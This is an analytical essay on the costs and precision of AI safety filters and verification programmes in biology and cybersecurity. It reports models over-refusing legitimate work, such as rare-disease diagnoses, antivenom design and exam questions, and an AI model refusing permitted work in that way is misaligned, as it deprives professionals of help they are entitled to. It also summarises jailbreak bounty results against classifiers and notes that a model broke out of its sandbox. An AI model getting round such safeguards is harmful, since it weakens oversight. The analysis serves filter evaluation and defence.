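A count of false positives gives the same weight to a block on a student revising for an exam as to a block on an engineer repairing a hospital network. To find the total cost, one would have to multiply the number of blocks each user gets by the value that a block destroys for that user, and then add up the results:

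total cost = *n*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*c*₂ + *n*₃*c*₃ + …,

where *n* is a user's number of blocks and *c* the average loss from each, including losses to other people.

Suppose 490 of the 500 mistaken blocks in the earlier example fall on ordinary users and cost 1 unit each, while the other 10 fall on high-impact users, whose work affects many other people, and cost 100 units each. The total cost is 490 + 1,000 = 1,490 units. If the company eliminates 400 of the ordinary users' blocks, it can truthfully announce 80% fewer false positives, but the total cost falls by only 27%. Eliminating just the 10 blocks on high-impact users would reduce false positives by only 2% but cut the total cost by 67%.

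Something similar may have happened in August 2026, when Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% but kept blocking virology and molecular design. Nobody can calculate how much of the harm to experts that update removed without knowing how much harm each kind of block does.

The sum must also include intended blocks, which set a vaccine developer back just as much as mistaken ones. If the ten expensive blocks in the example were intended, a count of false positives would omit them.

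The weight of 100 is an assumption. If *c* included only the user's own lost working time, few users would have a *c* 100 times the average. Ratios that large come from effects on other people, such as patients who would have received a drug sooner, and those effects are much harder to measure.

### A threshold for each user

If missing a harmful request causes a loss of *L* = 10,000 and mistakenly blocking a harmless one causes a loss of *C* = 1, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. For a high-impact user, for whom a mistaken block causes a loss of 100, the threshold is about 1%. The company should therefore block a request with a 0.1% chance of being harmful if it comes from an ordinary user, but allow it if it comes from a high-impact one.

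| Assumption | Threshold for an ordinary user (*C* = 1) | Threshold for a high-impact user (*C* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 10,000, and a block leaves the user with nothing | 0.01% | 1% |
| *L* is ten times larger | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Fallback preserves 90% of the value for legitimate users but gives attackers nothing | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Fallback preserves 90% of the value for legitimate users and attackers alike | 0.01% | 1% |

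A tenfold increase in *L* and a fallback that preserves 90% of the value have the same effect on the threshold, which depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If both apply, the high-impact user's threshold falls to 0.01%, the ordinary user's original threshold.

The last row is a problem for the argument that fallback justifies wide filters. Fallback justifies a wider filter only if the weaker model keeps most of its value for legitimate users and loses most of it for attackers. That is plausible for a question about blood-test results, which an attacker doesn't need answered, but much less plausible in virology, where legitimate users and attackers may want help with the same difficult task.

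An average of 90% can also hide a large difference between users. Fallback may preserve nearly all the value of an answer for someone with an everyday question and none for an expert whose task only the stronger model can do. The loss from a block is then 0.1 for the everyday user and 100 for the expert, so the two thresholds differ by a factor of about a thousand.

A filter that reads only text can't identify the user, so at best it can use the average cost of blocking the legitimate users who send that kind of request. If 1% of them are high-impact users, the average is about 2 and the threshold is 0.02%, so those users hardly affect the filter's decisions. If half of them are, the average is about 50 and the threshold is 0.5%.

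So the subject of a request is evidence about *C* as well as about the chance of harm. In an earlier example, specialist vocabulary raised that chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which was enough to justify a block. But if half of the legitimate users who write that way are high-impact users, the filter should allow the request by a wide margin. People who know the vocabulary may also be able to do more damage with the answer, but *L* would have to be about 50 times higher for these requests than for ordinary ones to justify the block.

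### Is the value really concentrated?

In computer security, the best evidence on these costs comes from roughly 50 organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months, an average of about 200 each. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

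These figures show that a small group can do a lot of valuable work with a strong model. They don't show how much less other users would have found, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was unusually important and gave no comparable figure for anyone else. The company also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If it is right, a short list of partners would leave out most of the high-impact users in security.

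The number of flaws is also a poor measure of the harm done by blocking one more search. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws that models find. While thousands of known flaws await repair, one more discovery may only add to the backlog. Blocking someone who is writing a patch for a known flaw could do more harm, which is a good reason for Anthropic's decision to treat such repairs as benign.

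For a century, researchers have studied how concentrated scientific output is, usually by counting papers and citations. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) describes the distribution of publications, funding and citations among individual scientists as extremely skewed. It cites work from the 1970s which found that only a tiny minority of scientists advance science through their published research.

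The degree of skew depends on what one counts, though. *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping* examined articles in three biomedical journals and found that the less-cited half received roughly 20% of the citations. That is less skewed than the familiar rule that 20% of the items account for 80% of the total.

Azoulay and colleagues studied how much leading scientists contribute to the work of others by comparing the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died. After the death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The eminent scientists had 47 coauthors on average, so the combined loss was roughly what two to four coauthors would have produced, in addition to the loss of the eminent scientist's own work. Output fell more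 among coauthors who worked on topics similar to the eminent scientist's, but no more when that scientist had good connections to funders, so the researchers concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

A later paper by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, suggests that the loss to the field may be less permanent. It followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in those subfields, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Within five years, the extra papers had made up for the whole decline, and these papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The researchers think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. This evidence suggests that when an expert is held back, the world loses less than that expert's full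 output, since others may take up the work.

Neither paper can show how much is lost when a filter blocks a request. A scientist's death removes their judgement, ideas and friendships all at once, whereas a filter removes one tool for some tasks and usually offers a weaker one instead. The blocked user may also be a doctoral student rather than a star scientist.

Even a star researcher's requests vary in value. *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* reports that, among 20 Nobel laureates and a group of other prize winners, about 15% of an author's papers drew about 85% of the citations. If the value of requests were as skewed as that, a user who loses 100 units of value per block on average would lose about 570 when an important request is blocked and about 18 when a routine one is. The average would then overstate the loss from most blocks. But filters don't block requests at random,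 and those they block from a virologist may well be the important ones.

### What users lose when a weaker model answers

A user whose request goes to a fallback model loses only the difference in ability between that model and the original one. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two models that still differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

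An overall difference of 0.7 percentage points can reflect a much larger one in the fields the filter guards, because the overall gap is the gap within those fields multiplied by their share of the test. For example, if the filter affects only one field, the gap within it would be 7 points if the field makes up 10% of the test, but 1.4 points if it makes up half. Some of the 0.7 points could also be chance.

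| Guarded field's share of the test | Drop in that field's score that would produce an overall gap of 0.7 points |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 points |
| 5% | 14 points |
| 1% | 70 points |

If the field makes up 1% of the test and Mythos does about as well there as elsewhere, Fable would have to fail almost every task in the field to account for the gap between their scores. A scientist in that field would have lost practically all the benefit, although the published average had hardly moved. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether this happened or whether a small loss was spread over many tasks. If a test contains no guarded tasks, the gap will be zero however strict the filter is.

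The same table gives some idea of how much a weaker model would preserve if it took over completely. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% with its safeguards on, which is about 78% of Mythos's score and below the 90% assumed above. But blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which probably preserve less.

For protein design, Anthropic lists scores only for Mythos and for Opus with its safeguards off. The two scores are close, but the public cannot use either model in the form tested. The table has no score for the public version of Fable, so a biologist cannot tell from it how well that version designs proteins.

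A laboratory experiment suggests that a weaker model can still be very useful when nothing blocks it. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos Preview each designed small proteins meant to attach to particular target proteins, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. In matching 48-hour sessions, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's. Both did better than the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical of such projects.

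Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Comparing that with Opus's 22.6% would exaggerate the gap, because Opus worked that way on only three targets. Opus also succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, where Mythos Preview failed and several expert groups have struggled. Anthropic doesn't know why. For a scientist working on that protein, a fallback to Opus could have been an improvement if Opus's own filters allowed the work.

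In cybersecurity, experts seem to lose more from a fallback on the hardest problems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that the other leading models it tried had all missed the same sixth of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. A defender with access to all those other models would still have missed those bugs, and one with only the fallback model could have missed more.

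The harm from losing a tool also depends on how much of a project the tool speeds up. Anthropic said in June that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to accelerate parts of drug design about tenfold. If a drug took 500 weeks to develop and 10 of those were spent on such design, the model would cut the 10 weeks to 1, so a block would delay the drug by nine weeks, or less than 2% of the project. Anthropic itself says that policy and operational bottlenecks account for much of drug development time. But a nine-week delay could matter a great deal for a vaccine during an epidemic.

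### What novices gained in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the harm a missed misuse could do. It reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps inexperienced people do complex laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience were each given up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. Half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other half had the internet without AI.

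The participants used a harmless virus, common in gene therapy, for tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants received no protocols or technical help and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through almost every stage of the work. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

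The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI slightly hindered participants, to 2.62.

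The pooled estimate across the core tasks was 1.32. Under the threshold rule, the loss this ratio implies depends heavily on the attacker's chance of success without the model. Suppose again that an attack would do 100 million times as much harm as a mistaken block. If a novice has a one-in-a-million chance without the model, multiplying that chance by 1.32 gives an *L* of 32, and the filter should allow any request with less than about a 3% chance of being harmful. If a skilled attacker starts with a 1% chance, the same ratio gives an *L* of 320,000.

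The starting chances are invented, and a ratio measured on novices may not hold for experts. Experts might gain less because they already know much of what the model tells them, or more because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues say the second effect may be one reason their results were weaker than the models' scores on biology tests had suggested. They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

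### What companies say about skilled attackers

The trial did not include trained, well-funded attackers, who are the main worry behind broad biology filters. Anthropic said in August that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it defined as capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. If that is correct, attackers' ability to switch to other models doesn't weaken the case for this filter. But the announcement includes no test results and doesn't name the alternatives Anthropic considered.

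In its June system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings suggest that the company fears faster or more reliable work by capable groups more than an entirely new kind of weapon from a beginner. The case for wide filters would then depend mostly on how much a model helps groups that already have expert staff, which no public trial has measured.

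Results that companies present as scientific progress are also indirect evidence of danger. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 of 34 virus protein shells. But a correct prediction is only one step towards a gene therapy or a dangerous virus, and the trial of novices suggests that good performance on a computer may translate poorly to the laboratory.

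Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate a model's danger. A high estimate advertises the model's abilities and justifies controls on who can use it, while a low one makes the model easier to sell to everyone. These motives don't prove an assessment wrong, but they are reasons to want outside tests. In cybersecurity, government institutes can run such tests in simulated networks. In biology, nobody should perform the dangerous version of the experiment, so testers have to rely on harmless substitutes like the virus in the trial.

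### Measurements that would narrow the range

To estimate the harm from a block, companies could start with what users do next. They already have records of the next few messages after a trigger, and could often tell from them whether the user accepted the weaker model's answer, rephrased the request or gave up. They could also use a short survey to ask blocked professionals how much time they lost and whether another tool did the job. Neither method would measure the effect on patients or on people whose software a defender protects, but both would distinguish a minor annoyance from an abandoned project.

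A stronger method would be to randomise access. If a verification programme had more qualified applicants than it could admit at once, the company could draw lots for the first places and, some months later, compare the work of those admitted with the work of those still waiting. That would measure what experts accomplish with and without the stronger model. Benchmark scores for each guarded field, from Fable with fallback switched on, would be easier to obtain and would at least show whether a small average gap includes a large loss in some fields.

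The obvious way to measure the harm from a missed misuse is to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and with trained biologists as well as novices. For comparison, one group should have the fallback model and another the best model anyone can download. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as in 2025, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Recording progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues did, would yield more information from fewer people, since even participants who never finish contribute to the result.

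## Can filters become more precise without missing more misuse?

A company can reduce its filter's false positives by raising the threshold for a block, but the filter will then miss more misuse. Many arguments for broad blocking assume that a company has to choose between these two errors. People who want narrower filters hope that a better filter would reduce both. Evidence since 2025 supports that hope for the average user, but much less clearly for experts.

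### Two ways to reduce false positives

Suppose a filter scores every request and blocks those that score above a threshold. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 4, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Filter | Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (harmful requests average 4) | 2.5 | 0.62% | 6.7% |
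| Original, with a higher threshold | 3.5 | 0.02% | 31% |
| Improved (harmful requests average 5) | 3.5 | 0.02% | 6.7% |

Raising the original filter's threshold removes about 96% of its false positives, but the filter then misses 31% of harmful requests. The improved filter produces equally few false positives and misses no more misuse than the original did at the lower threshold, because it is better at separating harmful from harmless requests, an ability engineers call discrimination.

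A company that announced only the fall from 0.62% to 0.02% could have made either change. To tell which, an outsider would need to know the share of harmful requests that the filter missed before and after the change, measured on the same test set.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented attempt to better distinguish harmful from harmless content began with the Constitutional Classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025. These filters, like Anthropic's later ones, learn from examples based on written rules, which the researchers call a "constitution". A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category of content. The researchers then have these translated, paraphrased and restyled so that the filter learns to recognise the content in many forms.

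Adding examples generated from the rules about harmless content, such as explanations of school chemistry, improved the filter's resistance to attack by more than 40%. This is probably because the researchers had fixed a limit on false positives. A filter that recognises harmless requests more reliably can use a lower threshold without exceeding that limit, so it catches more attacks.

In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 or more hours attacking an early prototype filter without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version aimed at the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74%, and fewer attacks from the programme succeeded against it. It reduced both false refusals and missed misuse, as a filter that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests should. But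 the participants had developed their attacks against the prototype, so the later version had an easier test.

The often-quoted 0.38% comes from another version, which guarded only against chemical weapons. That version blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, while the unguarded model blocked 14%. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over the unguarded model, and Anthropic said in its February 2025 announcement that the increase was not statistically significant.

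The average also hid large differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues tested the same filters on three collections of harmless chemistry content.

| Material | Wrongly blocked by the filters |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without filters |
| Chemistry exam questions from MMLU | 1.5% |
| Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA | 26% |

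The researchers think the filters did not understand difficult chemistry well enough to judge it. When they trained larger filters and kept robustness fixed, mistakes on chemistry questions generally became rarer. This suggests that a more capable filter could fix many of these errors, though it would not help chemists whose requests the policy deliberately blocks.

### Two stages and a probe

In January 2026, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers++, a successor system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computation.

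To reduce computation, Anthropic added a lightweight first filter that sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final system, the stronger filter refused roughly one in 110 of the exchanges it received. This design's weakness is that misuse the first filter misses never reaches the second. If the first filter flagged 98% of harmful exchanges and the second blocked 97% of those, the whole system would block about 95%.

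The low-compute filter in the final system is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Its score can jump on a single odd word, so the researchers smooth it over neighbouring words to avoid false positives.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the system averages the probe's score with the external filter's, weighting them roughly equally. Averaging helps if the two make different mistakes. In the earlier example, harmful and harmless requests were 4 standard deviations apart. If two filters of that quality made independent errors, averaging their scores would increase the separation to about 5.7. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, it would be about 5, the same as the improved filter in the table. If they always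 made the same errors, the separation would stay at 4. Anthropic found that the probe agreed less with an external filter than two external filters agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with an external filter worked better than using either alone.

The researchers compared four systems, using rebuilt versions of the 2025 filters as the baseline.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Queries refused |
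|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 filters | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together roughly halved both the weaknesses and the refusals, which is good evidence that the filter got better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate use. The last step mostly saved money. It also reduced the number of weaknesses found, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, so part of the gain in robustness may have come from a stricter threshold.

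Anthropic reports a 40-fold saving in computing relative to the compute-intensive single filter in the second row. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 filters, the saving is about 29-fold. The system now adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, down from 23.7% in 2025, which makes it practical for a company to use a better filter for difficult cases.

Anthropic also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. That figure mixes conversations with queries and compares an increase with a total, so the drop of about a third from the rebuilt filters remains the fairer figure.

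Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. A rate based on one finding is very uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be five times higher, which would be worse than the rate measured for the rebuilt 2025 filters. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system without the probe, although this took considerable effort.

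When the researchers compared the probe with external filters, they set the thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of general conversations. At that setting, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external filters did, though the researchers did not publish the rates. The external filter can correct some of these mistakes in the final system, but the probe still has slightly more than half the weight. A system with a lower average refusal rate could therefore be worse for scientists than the one it replaced.

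### What biology benchmarks found

Early tests of over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, covered many subjects at once. XSTest used 250 harmless prompts that looked dangerous. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history and also cites a small test on controlled substances, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

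Their own benchmark has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording. The first version targets an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. They ran each of these 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. To measure discrimination, they subtracted the refusal rate for human proteins from the rate for the most dangerous targets.

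| Model | Refused, human protein | Refused, most dangerous targets | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 79 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled and the model caught nothing extra, as one would expect from a lower threshold for refusing. But Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets, so RefusalBench could not show an improvement there. Opus 4.7 may have been better at resisting disguised requests, which the benchmark does not measure. Refusing all those prompts is not clearly a success either, because they describe legitimate research, and a scientist who works on toxins would regard a 100% refusal rate as the problem.

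*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a company can catch more misuse with little effect on harmless users. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, of which a public model should refuse 398 and answer 144. The researchers tested 52 models and retested four of them in July 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in May and 73.5% in July, while its rate of answering harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. None of its refusals came from a filter outside the model in May, but nearly all of them did in July.

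A change of two percentage points is small on this test but would be very large on ordinary traffic, since it is 40 times the 0.05% that Sonnet 4.5's filter refused. The 144 harmless prompts are too few to detect a change of a few hundredths of a point. Of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse, 149 concern dual-use research, a category that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists. When Gemini's new filter blocks a virologist's legitimate question of this kind, the block counts as correct on BioTIER.

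Strict models also differed in how many harmless prompts they refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Several other Claude models refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts and still answered 86% to 89% of the harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 made most of their mistakes on harmless questions close to a dangerous subject.

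Even the four strictest models answered some dangerous prompts. A single subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of them. A company could fix this by adding the subject to its written rules and retraining the filter, which should affect far fewer harmless requests than lowering the threshold across all of biology.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem: nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and software tested refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. The study gave AI agents 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks whose danger becomes clear only after analysis of the attached data. One routine task asked for proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which a scientist might need to develop an antivenom. Across the combinations, refusal rates ranged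 from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the dangerous ones.

Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had examined the data. If a filter reacts mainly to words such as "toxin", no threshold will let it distinguish the antivenom task from a dangerous task that avoids such words. The result is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers wrote the dangerous tasks to avoid suspicious wording. They also say that an ideal system might reasonably refuse some routine tasks. Still, the result shows that a strict filter can miss a great deal.

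Wintermute and colleagues suggest that models could find more hidden dangers by reasoning about the data. When they asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the dangerous tasks, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5 itself also refused more routine tasks, rising from 4% to 20% in one setup, in addition to the 40% that OpenAI's filter blocked. So far, this looks more like greater caution overall than a better ability to tell dangerous tasks from routine ones. The sample is small because the filters blocked so many tasks before the models could consider them.

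These results do not carry over directly to cybersecurity, where the missing information is often whether the owner of a system has authorised an attack. Analysing the code more carefully will not reveal that.

### The August 2026 biology update

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for judging Anthropic's August update. Before the update, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam and 20% of questions about biomedical research abstracts. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the same questions. Those three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 licensing questions that Fable 5 failed or refused, so most were not especially hard.

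According to the paper's figures, Fable 5 refused about 30% of the licensing questions on basic science and about 3% of the clinical ones. It also refused 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases, in which it had to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Doctors who specialise in rare diseases are a small group, and their work has little to do with weapons.

When the researchers reworded the rare-disease prompt, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused before. It refused 99.7% of the cases in a collection of mostly inherited metabolic disorders and 48.8% in another collection, where many of the answered cases involved autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these two rates to the original prompt, but the rates probably come from the reworded one, because the refusals across all the collections add up to 1,011. With either prompt, the refusal rate differed greatly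 between medical specialties.

Anthropic achieved its 85% cut in biology fallbacks by rewriting the filter's rules to describe permitted uses in much more detail, asking internal and external experts for comments, and retraining the filter. The new rules still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic says the new filter has better discrimination, meaning it is better at recognising subtle differences between harmless and dual-use requests. Its diagram also shows a smaller safety margin, which has the same effect as a higher threshold. The company checked that the filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it did not publish a miss rate for either version. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 85% came from each change, or whether the filter now misses more misuse. Publishing a single percentage for each version would not show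 attackers which requests get through, and Anthropic published similar figures for its 2025 classifiers.

The 85% reduction is also weak evidence that professionals had fewer fallbacks. Suppose that, of every 100 fallbacks before the update, 90 affected lay users and 10 affected professionals. The update could have achieved the same reduction by removing 85 of the lay users' fallbacks and none of the professionals'.

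| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay users | 90 | 5 | −94% |
| Professionals | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Total | 100 | 15 | −85% |

Professionals would now account for two thirds of the fallbacks, although they had as many as before. If the reduction had been equal for both groups, their fallbacks would have fallen from 10 to 1.5. The overall reduction is the same in both cases. The split between lay users and professionals is hypothetical, but the subjects Anthropic kept blocking suggest that virologists' experience was closer to the first case. Doctors probably gained more than virologists, because Anthropic says the update allows more clinical work. Repeating the tests by Okonkwo and colleagues on the updated model would show how much more, including for specialists in rare diseases.

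### Testing a filter on experts

A company could miss this problem even if it tested a random sample of its traffic. If virologists send 0.1% of requests, a random sample of 100,000 includes only about 100 of theirs. Even if the filter's true trigger rate for virologists were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance (0.97^100) that none of those 100 requests triggered it. A company that saw no triggers therefore could not confidently rule out a rate of nearly 3%, about 60 times the 0.05% average for Sonnet 4.5.

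As a rule of thumb, zero triggers in *n* independent requests rules out rates above about 3/*n*. To show that virologists' rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 of their requests without a single trigger. Since virologists send only 0.1% of all requests, a random sample would need about 3 million requests to include that many. The company could use far fewer by oversampling, which means drawing 3,000 requests from virologists and giving them their true weight of 0.1% when calculating the overall average. The requests should come from many people, since 3,000 requests from five laboratories would show little about virologists elsewhere.

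The company first has to find the experts. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to pick out conversations about chemistry, which is easy at scale but also selects students and curious amateurs. People in a verified access programme are a better sample of professionals. Their filters may be relaxed, so the company would have to run the public filter on their requests in the background and record what it would have blocked.

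Test sets written by experts can reveal problems before a model's release, when there is no traffic to sample, and can include rare tasks that even a large sample might miss. Each item should be labelled according to the company's policy, so that a failure shows whether the filter made a mistake or enforced a rule. A test set cannot show how often a filter will block working scientists, because the experts who write it decide how many difficult questions to include. Companies could also train their filters on published questions, which is one reason to keep part of the set secret.

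Once a company can measure each group's false-positive rate, it can set a cap for each group. Sharma and colleagues already used separate caps for different kinds of data. They tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while staying within three caps. For general conversations, the caps were 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model for longer ones and 5% for single questions. The third cap allowed an increase of up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench. None covered professional chemistry, and the filters blocked 26% of the graduate-level questions. A fourth cap, set below 26% for such questions, would have ruled out that combination of thresholds.

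A cap can increase misses unless the filter also improves. In the earlier example, suppose virologists' harmless requests have an average score of 2 instead of 0, because they share vocabulary with harmful ones. At a threshold of 3.5, the improved filter blocks 6.7% of them, almost 300 times the rate for other harmless requests. To meet a cap of 1% for virologists, the company would have to raise the threshold to about 4.3, and the filter would then miss 25% of harmful requests instead of 6.7%.

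But if retraining on examples written by virologists lowered their average score to 1.1, the filter would meet the cap at the old threshold without missing more misuse. The cap therefore gives the company a reason to retrain the filter, since it could no longer reach its target by helping only lay users. Retraining cannot help when a virologist and an attacker would send exactly the same text, a problem verified access is meant to solve.

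### Appeals that return to training

Blocked experts could supply many of the examples that a filter needs. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding harmless subjects that an earlier filter had blocked too often, adding them to the rules and retraining. Their collection of ordinary harmless requests came from outside contractors rather than from users' traffic, so it probably contained few questions of the kind a working virologist asks.

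An appeal can improve the filter only if someone who knows the field reviews the blocked request and decides whether the policy allows it. If it does, the request can become a training example, or the reviewer can write a similar one that contains no confidential details. If the policy forbids the request, the filter shouldn't be retrained to allow it, and the user should be told to apply for verified access instead. A button that only records a complaint doesn't produce a training example or tell the user about verified access.

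The company should keep some successful appeals out of the training data and use them to test the next version. Otherwise the filter may learn to allow those particular requests without getting better at similar ones. Reviewers should also check a random sample of blocks that nobody appealed, because many busy professionals will switch to another tool instead of appealing. If reviewers overturned 60% of appeals, that would not mean 60% of all blocks were wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they are sure the block was a mistake.

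An attacker who repeatedly appeals blocks on requests close to a dangerous subject might persuade reviewers to allow a little more each time. The company can guard against this by testing every retrained filter on a fixed set of harmful requests and rejecting any version that misses more of them than the previous one. This check would also produce the miss rate that Anthropic left out of its August announcement.

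## Does verification reach the right people and stop the wrong ones?

Like a safety filter, a verification programme turns away some legitimate experts and admits some malicious users. It also doesn't help experts who never apply, and they don't appear in the company's records.

Suppose 10,000 legitimate professionals need a looser filter. If 60% of them know about the programme, 70% of those meet its conditions, 80% of those eligible apply and the company approves 90% of applicants, about 3,000 get in. The company would see a 90% approval rate, but about 70% of the professionals who needed a looser filter would still have the public one. Raising the approval rate to 99% would add about 300 people, while raising awareness from 60% to 90% would add about 1,500. These percentages are assumptions, but an approval rate is a poor measure of how many experts a programme reaches.

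### Waiting times and entry requirements

Anthropic's October 2026 rules for its cybersecurity programme require applicants to have a paid plan or an account with a linked cloud provider or other platform. Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. Only an owner or administrator can apply for an organisation, so a blocked employee without either role has to persuade someone who has one to apply.

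| Tier | Target time for a decision | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days | Identity, a description of their security work, basic account security |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand | Also an established testing team or firm, and stricter security |
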